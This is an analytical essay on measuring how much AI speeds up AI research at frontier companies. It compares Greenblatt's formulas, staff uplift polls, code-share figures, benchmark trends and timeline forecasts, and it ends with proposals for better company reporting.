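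Greenblatt's formulas give about 11x for this scenario at a λ of 0.5, although 900 times the labour is far outside the range for which he intended them. With σ at 0.5, AI progress couldn't exceed 1.8x, which is just below the researchers' lowest estimate and so is weak evidence against such a low elasticity. Forethought found the interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviewees were also imagining AI that can do everything a researcher does, so their answers don't show how much today's agents help.

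### What would it take to double AI progress?

The three published answers to this question differ widely. Greenblatt's formulas give a serial labour acceleration of about 5x. He understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic had observed, which would be about 40x.

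The gap between 5x and 8x is small given the uncertainty in the constants. Greenblatt calls his formulas a simplified version of the AI Futures model with somewhat different constants. Either lowering his labour exponent from 0.55 to 0.44 or lowering the share of progress due to algorithms from two thirds to 47% would give 8x.

The 40x is harder to explain if it means serial labour acceleration. By Greenblatt's formulas, staff who were 40 times as fast would make AI progress more than 5 times as fast. According to Redwood Research's post, he is very sceptical that the effect would be only 2x. But 40x may not be a serial acceleration. Anthropic multiplied the result of its Slack poll, which asked about output on core projects, and the card warns that uplift on individual tasks doesn't translate one-for-one into faster research.

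The researcher whose core projects used to fill 60% of her week was 1.8 times as fast overall when AI made her 4 times as fast at those projects. If AI made her 40 times as fast at them, she would still be only 2.4 times as fast overall. If everyone at a company were like her, the poll result would rise from 4x to 40x, but AI progress would only go from 1.26x to 1.41x by Greenblatt's formulas. In practice, AI that good would probably help with the rest of her week too, so the example shows only that a poll result of 40x can occur with progress below 2x. Greenblatt accepts that the estimate could be reasonable if Anthropic meant the score its informal survey might show once progress has doubled.

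Anthropic may also have assumed that compute limits research more than Greenblatt assumed. The card says that promising ideas need testing at scale, and with a σ of about 0.55, even a true 40x serial acceleration would only double AI progress. The card also says that returns to research diminish over time, which Greenblatt's formulas leave out. Anthropic hasn't published the elasticity it used, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these differences contributes.

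Later figures suggest that 40x was too high even as a poll result. By the autumn, METR already estimated the AI progress speedup at 1.9x, while the staff's self-ratings had reached only 12x.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A company could double its rate of progress and then stay at that rate, or faster progress could produce better AI that speeds up progress again. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which is more likely. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI is enough to keep speeding up progress, without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is:

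return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

One estimate of the return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research inputs grow. Algorithms have become roughly three times better each year, and research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so the estimated return is about 1. At that return, a company whose algorithms get 1% better needs about 1% more research effort to keep improving them at the same rate.

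They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Past models imply a value of 6.5 for the effect of algorithms, so making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by 0.065 points. A one-point gain therefore takes roughly a 15% improvement in efficiency.

The remaining term is how much research effort rises with each index point. The product exceeds 1 if this term is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15%.

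Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on this term, so they used Anthropic's poll. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made staff four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. They conclude that the feedback wasn't strong enough to sustain an acceleration over that period.

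The 9% is probably too high, because the 4x probably overstates the gain and because research effort also includes compute. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, a true 4x adds about 5% per point, and his estimate of 1.55x adds only 1.5%. The 4x also came from staff who used Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold each year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% would then be enough, but the 5% still wouldn't. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February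 to hundreds of dollars a day by late August. If research inputs grew ninefold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would be 31%.

An average since February 2025 could also hide a recent increase in the effect per index point, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be rising. The staff's self-ratings rose threefold between March and the autumn. Taken at face value and weighted by Greenblatt's exponent, that rise would meet the 15% condition if Anthropic's best internal model had gained fewer than about 4 index points in that time. But the error in those ratings may also have grown.

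Even if the condition held at first, it might not last. AI could quickly improve the parts of model development where results are easy to check, then run out of improvements there. For example, software that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Further progress would then depend on the parts AI hadn't sped up. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

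In a note METR published in July 2026, Cunningham and Whitfill call the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link in the loop is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. They list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

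## Can a reported share still be used in a forecast?

A forecaster can convert a code share into a speedup in AI progress by assuming values for everything the share doesn't measure. The two cases below start from an 80% share of merged code, the figure Anthropic reported for May 2026. The other inputs are invented, so neither case is an estimate for Anthropic.

### One share, two speedups

In the low case, coding used to take 20 of every 100 hours of research work. AI now does 80% of the coding, which saves 16 hours, but people spend 8 hours instructing it and checking its work. AI helps with nothing else. In the high case, coding used to take 40 of every 100 hours. AI now does 32 hours of that coding, nobody has to instruct or check it, and it also cuts the time for all other work by a third.

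| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Coding hours before AI, out of 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Coding hours AI takes over | 16 | 32 |
| Hours spent instructing and checking | 8 | 0 |
| Hours AI saves on other work | 0 | 20 |
| Hours people need for the same work | 92 | 48 |
| Labour speedup | 1.09x | 2.1x |
| AI R&D speedup | 1.05x | 1.5x |
| AI progress speedup | 1.03x | 1.33x |

The last two rows use Greenblatt's constants and assume that AI doesn't change the amount of compute. Both cases also assume that the 80% of lines AI writes used to take 80% of the coding time, that staff can put every saved hour to use, and that AI adds no code beyond what people would have written.

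The last of these assumptions is clearly false for Anthropic, where engineers merged eight times as much code as before. Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5x labour speedup counts the extra code and would give a 1.44x speedup in AI progress, so the high case is not an upper limit.

The assumption about work other than coding, which a code share doesn't measure, changes the labour speedup most. If the only change to the low case is that AI cuts a third off all other work, the labour speedup rises from 1.09x to 1.53x and the progress speedup from 1.03x to 1.18x. Either doubling the hours that coding used to take or removing the time spent instructing and checking AI raises them to only 1.19x and 1.07x. In the high case, Greenblatt's exponent matters about as much. With a labour exponent of 0.3, the progress speedup falls from 1.33x to 1.16x, the same as if AI didn't help with other work.

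### What the benchmark trend rules out

Forecasters can also work backward from how fast models have improved. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Forecasters can still use them to rule out very large effects.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Epoch AI put the trend at 14 points a year in September 2026, and the AI Futures Project used 15 in its August forecast. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Between early 2025 and May 2026, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from low single digits to over 80%.

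If an 80% share meant that AI progress was five times as fast, and other leading companies had similar shares, the index would now be rising by about 75 points a year. Even a 50% share would mean 30 points a year by the shortcut formula, and Kwa thinks AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025. The scores of released models have not risen at anything like these rates.

The index can't distinguish between the two illustrations, though. A 1.33x speedup would raise the index's growth from 15 points a year to 20, which adds less than 2 points over the four months from May to September. The low case would add about half a point over a whole year.

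A steady trend also doesn't show that AI contributed little, because research gets harder and progress might have slowed without AI's help. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year, yet the index kept rising at roughly the same pace. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

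Changes in training compute can hide a speedup from AI or look like one. In May, Todd suggested that Mythos Preview's strong results might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that couldn't continue.

AI's help also takes time to affect the scores. A model released in September 2026 reflects research from months earlier, when staff had weaker AI. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used this delay to argue that any acceleration caused by AI would have come from an earlier model. Greenblatt replied in a footnote to Redwood Research's post that this seemed backward, because if a weaker model had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should do so even more.

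The trend can also change for reasons unrelated to who writes the code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. They arrived in 2024, when Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code.

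### Level and rate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam distinguishes between level and rate. A code share is a level because it measures how much AI does at a given time. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast and its help then stopped growing, the index would rise by 20 points a year instead of 15, by Greenblatt's formula, and could keep rising at that rate without speeding up again. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's help grows enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. You can't tell whether that is happening from a share that stays at 90%.

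Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest a smaller gap: research productivity rises 9% per index point, and it would need to rise about 15%. Replacing the poll's 4x with Greenblatt's 1.55x would make the gap tenfold, so the disagreement is largely about how far to trust the poll.

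### What the unreleased models add

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained 2x acceleration attributable to AI, though thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 put the figure at 1.7x, and METR's November figure of 1.9x was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Days later, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had met its threshold.

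METR's result depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that adding models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4x. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

If AI caused 80% of the speedup, as METR guesses, its contribution was about 1.7x (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), well above the 1.33x of the high case. By Greenblatt's constants, reaching 1.7x would take a labour speedup of about 3.7x. To reach that in the high case, AI would have to cut all the other work by about 60%, even if it wrote 90% of the code and nobody had to check it. AI may be doing so, or it may help in ways that don't save staff time, such as generating training material. The constants or METR's 80% could also be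 wrong.

Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to thezvi. That is within the range of the two illustrations, so this way of reasoning may have underestimated AI's effect at Anthropic.

Caution is also warranted in the other direction, because METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is much less capable in real work. He cites OpenAI's records of how long a research task its agents can complete 80% of the time. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so Naam's argument doesn't show how much Anthropic's own research has sped up. Benchmarks may also become less useful as a check, because the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model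 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### What a share is good for

A company can automatically calculate the share of its code written by AI every month, without asking staff to imagine working without AI. If it keeps the definition fixed, it can see whether that share is rising and roughly when it changed. In Redwood Research's post on the 90% claim, Greenblatt wrote that nobody knows how to convert the share into a speedup, but that AI's share of merged lines has some predictive signal and is easier to measure than the total speedup.

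The share becomes less informative as it nears 100%. The table applies higher shares to the two cases and leaves everything else the same.

| AI's share of code | Low case, AI progress | High case, AI progress | 1 / (1 − share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.03x | 1.33x | 5x |
| 90% | 1.04x | 1.38x | 10x |
| 99% | 1.04x | 1.43x | 100x |

Once AI writes nearly all the code, further gains have to come from less checking or more help with other work, and neither raises the share. Anthropic's share had little room to rise after May. According to The Indian Express, staff using the best internal model in the autumn rated their productivity at twice what others had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these ratings very weak evidence, but they can reflect a change that the share would not.

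Small counting errors also matter more when the reported AI share is high. If a company mistakenly credits humans with 1% of its lines that AI wrote, the error makes up a twentieth of the lines credited to humans when the reported AI share is 80%, and half of them when it is 98%.

### How the AI Futures Project uses uplift

The AI Futures Project's main method in August 2026 relied on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it to forecast when AI will pass the test for an Automated Coder, which is that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

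Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2x in August, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

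The forecast depends less on the starting value than one might expect. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from METR's late-2025 trial, as roughly a lower limit. Starting there makes the forecast date only two years later, in the spring of 2030. If the uplift is 2x but the doubling time is 3.5 months, the date is earlier, in November 2027. A forecaster using this method therefore needs several comparable measurements over time, not just one accurate measurement.

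The available measurements aren't very comparable. Anthropic surveyed 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users on its staff about Sonnet 4.5 and got a median of 1.25x. Seven months later, it surveyed 130 staff volunteers about Mythos Preview and got a geometric mean of 4x. Together, these results imply that uplift minus 1 doubled about every 2 months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

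Staff bias can matter for the doubling time even if it hasn't been growing, contrary to what the forecasters argue, because the early figure is so close to 1x. If staff overestimated by a factor of 1.2 both times, the true figures were 1.04x and 3.3x, and the doubling time falls to 1.2 months. If they overestimated by a factor of more than 1.25, as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did, Sonnet 4.5 made the staff slower and there is no doubling time to calculate.

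The group also makes forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. It gives uplift the most weight because the uplift an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than the revenue or time horizon it would have. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. In its full model, the percentage of coding tasks that AI has automated follows an S-shaped curve. The model calculates this share of tasks, and a company's share of merged lines can't simply replace it.

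Anthropic had published its 80% figure in June, but the August update shortened the group's forecasts only slightly. METR's estimate of the AI progress speedup had a much larger effect. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, would exist before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected one in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. They published quickly and warned that their modelling could contain errors, though they doubted any would undermine the main conclusions.

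### What companies would need to report

Greenblatt, METR and Kwa have each proposed better data on how much AI helps staff. A paper by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity, proposes data on later steps in the conversion to a research speedup. It would require companies to report the share of research they have automated, the pace of progress, how they divide research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

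| What to report | What it would inform |
|---|---|
| Code share, with an exact definition | How much of the coding AI does |
| Time-use records | Share of work to labour speedup |
| Exact survey wording, and how long people spent answering | How to interpret a reported labour speedup |
| Questions about value, and managers' estimates | Labour speedup, without counting low-value extra tasks in full |
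| The same outside survey at every company | Labour speedup, compared between companies |
| Division of spending between staff and compute | Labour speedup to AI R&D speedup |
| Scores of all models, including unreleased ones, and their training compute | AI R&D speedup to AI progress speedup |

Time-use records would replace some of the least certain inputs in the two illustrations. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, which is roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. If the true figure was 30%, his basic formula gives a labour speedup of 1.9x instead of 2.8x. Companies can record how much time staff now spend coding, gaining context and checking, though it is too late to do this for 2024. Current records would also show how well extra code replaces other work. In Kwa's model, researchers now spend 17% of their time coding if extra code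 is a poor replacement and 83% if it is a good one.

METR recommends that surveys ask how much more value people produce, use a large enough sample, and be repeated with the same people. It would also like several AI companies to run the same survey. Greenblatt would prefer a third party to run such surveys, partly because Anthropic doesn't seem very interested in doing careful ones itself. He also wants Anthropic to publish its view of its serial labour acceleration, along with the views of key individuals such as co-founder Jared Kaplan. That would show whether the leadership believes a number like 4x or is only reporting a poll result.

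Anthropic's estimate that doubling AI progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed depends on a model of research that the company hasn't published. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic either describe the model, even informally, or let outsiders review it in private. Unlike better staff surveys, a review could help convert a labour speedup into an AI R&D speedup.

Companies have a reason to withhold some of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions of METR's report. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks. That is a serious objection to publishing which research tasks AI has sped up most, and perhaps to publishing detailed spending. It hardly applies to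 the wording of a survey question, the definition of a code share, or the number of hours staff spend checking AI's work.
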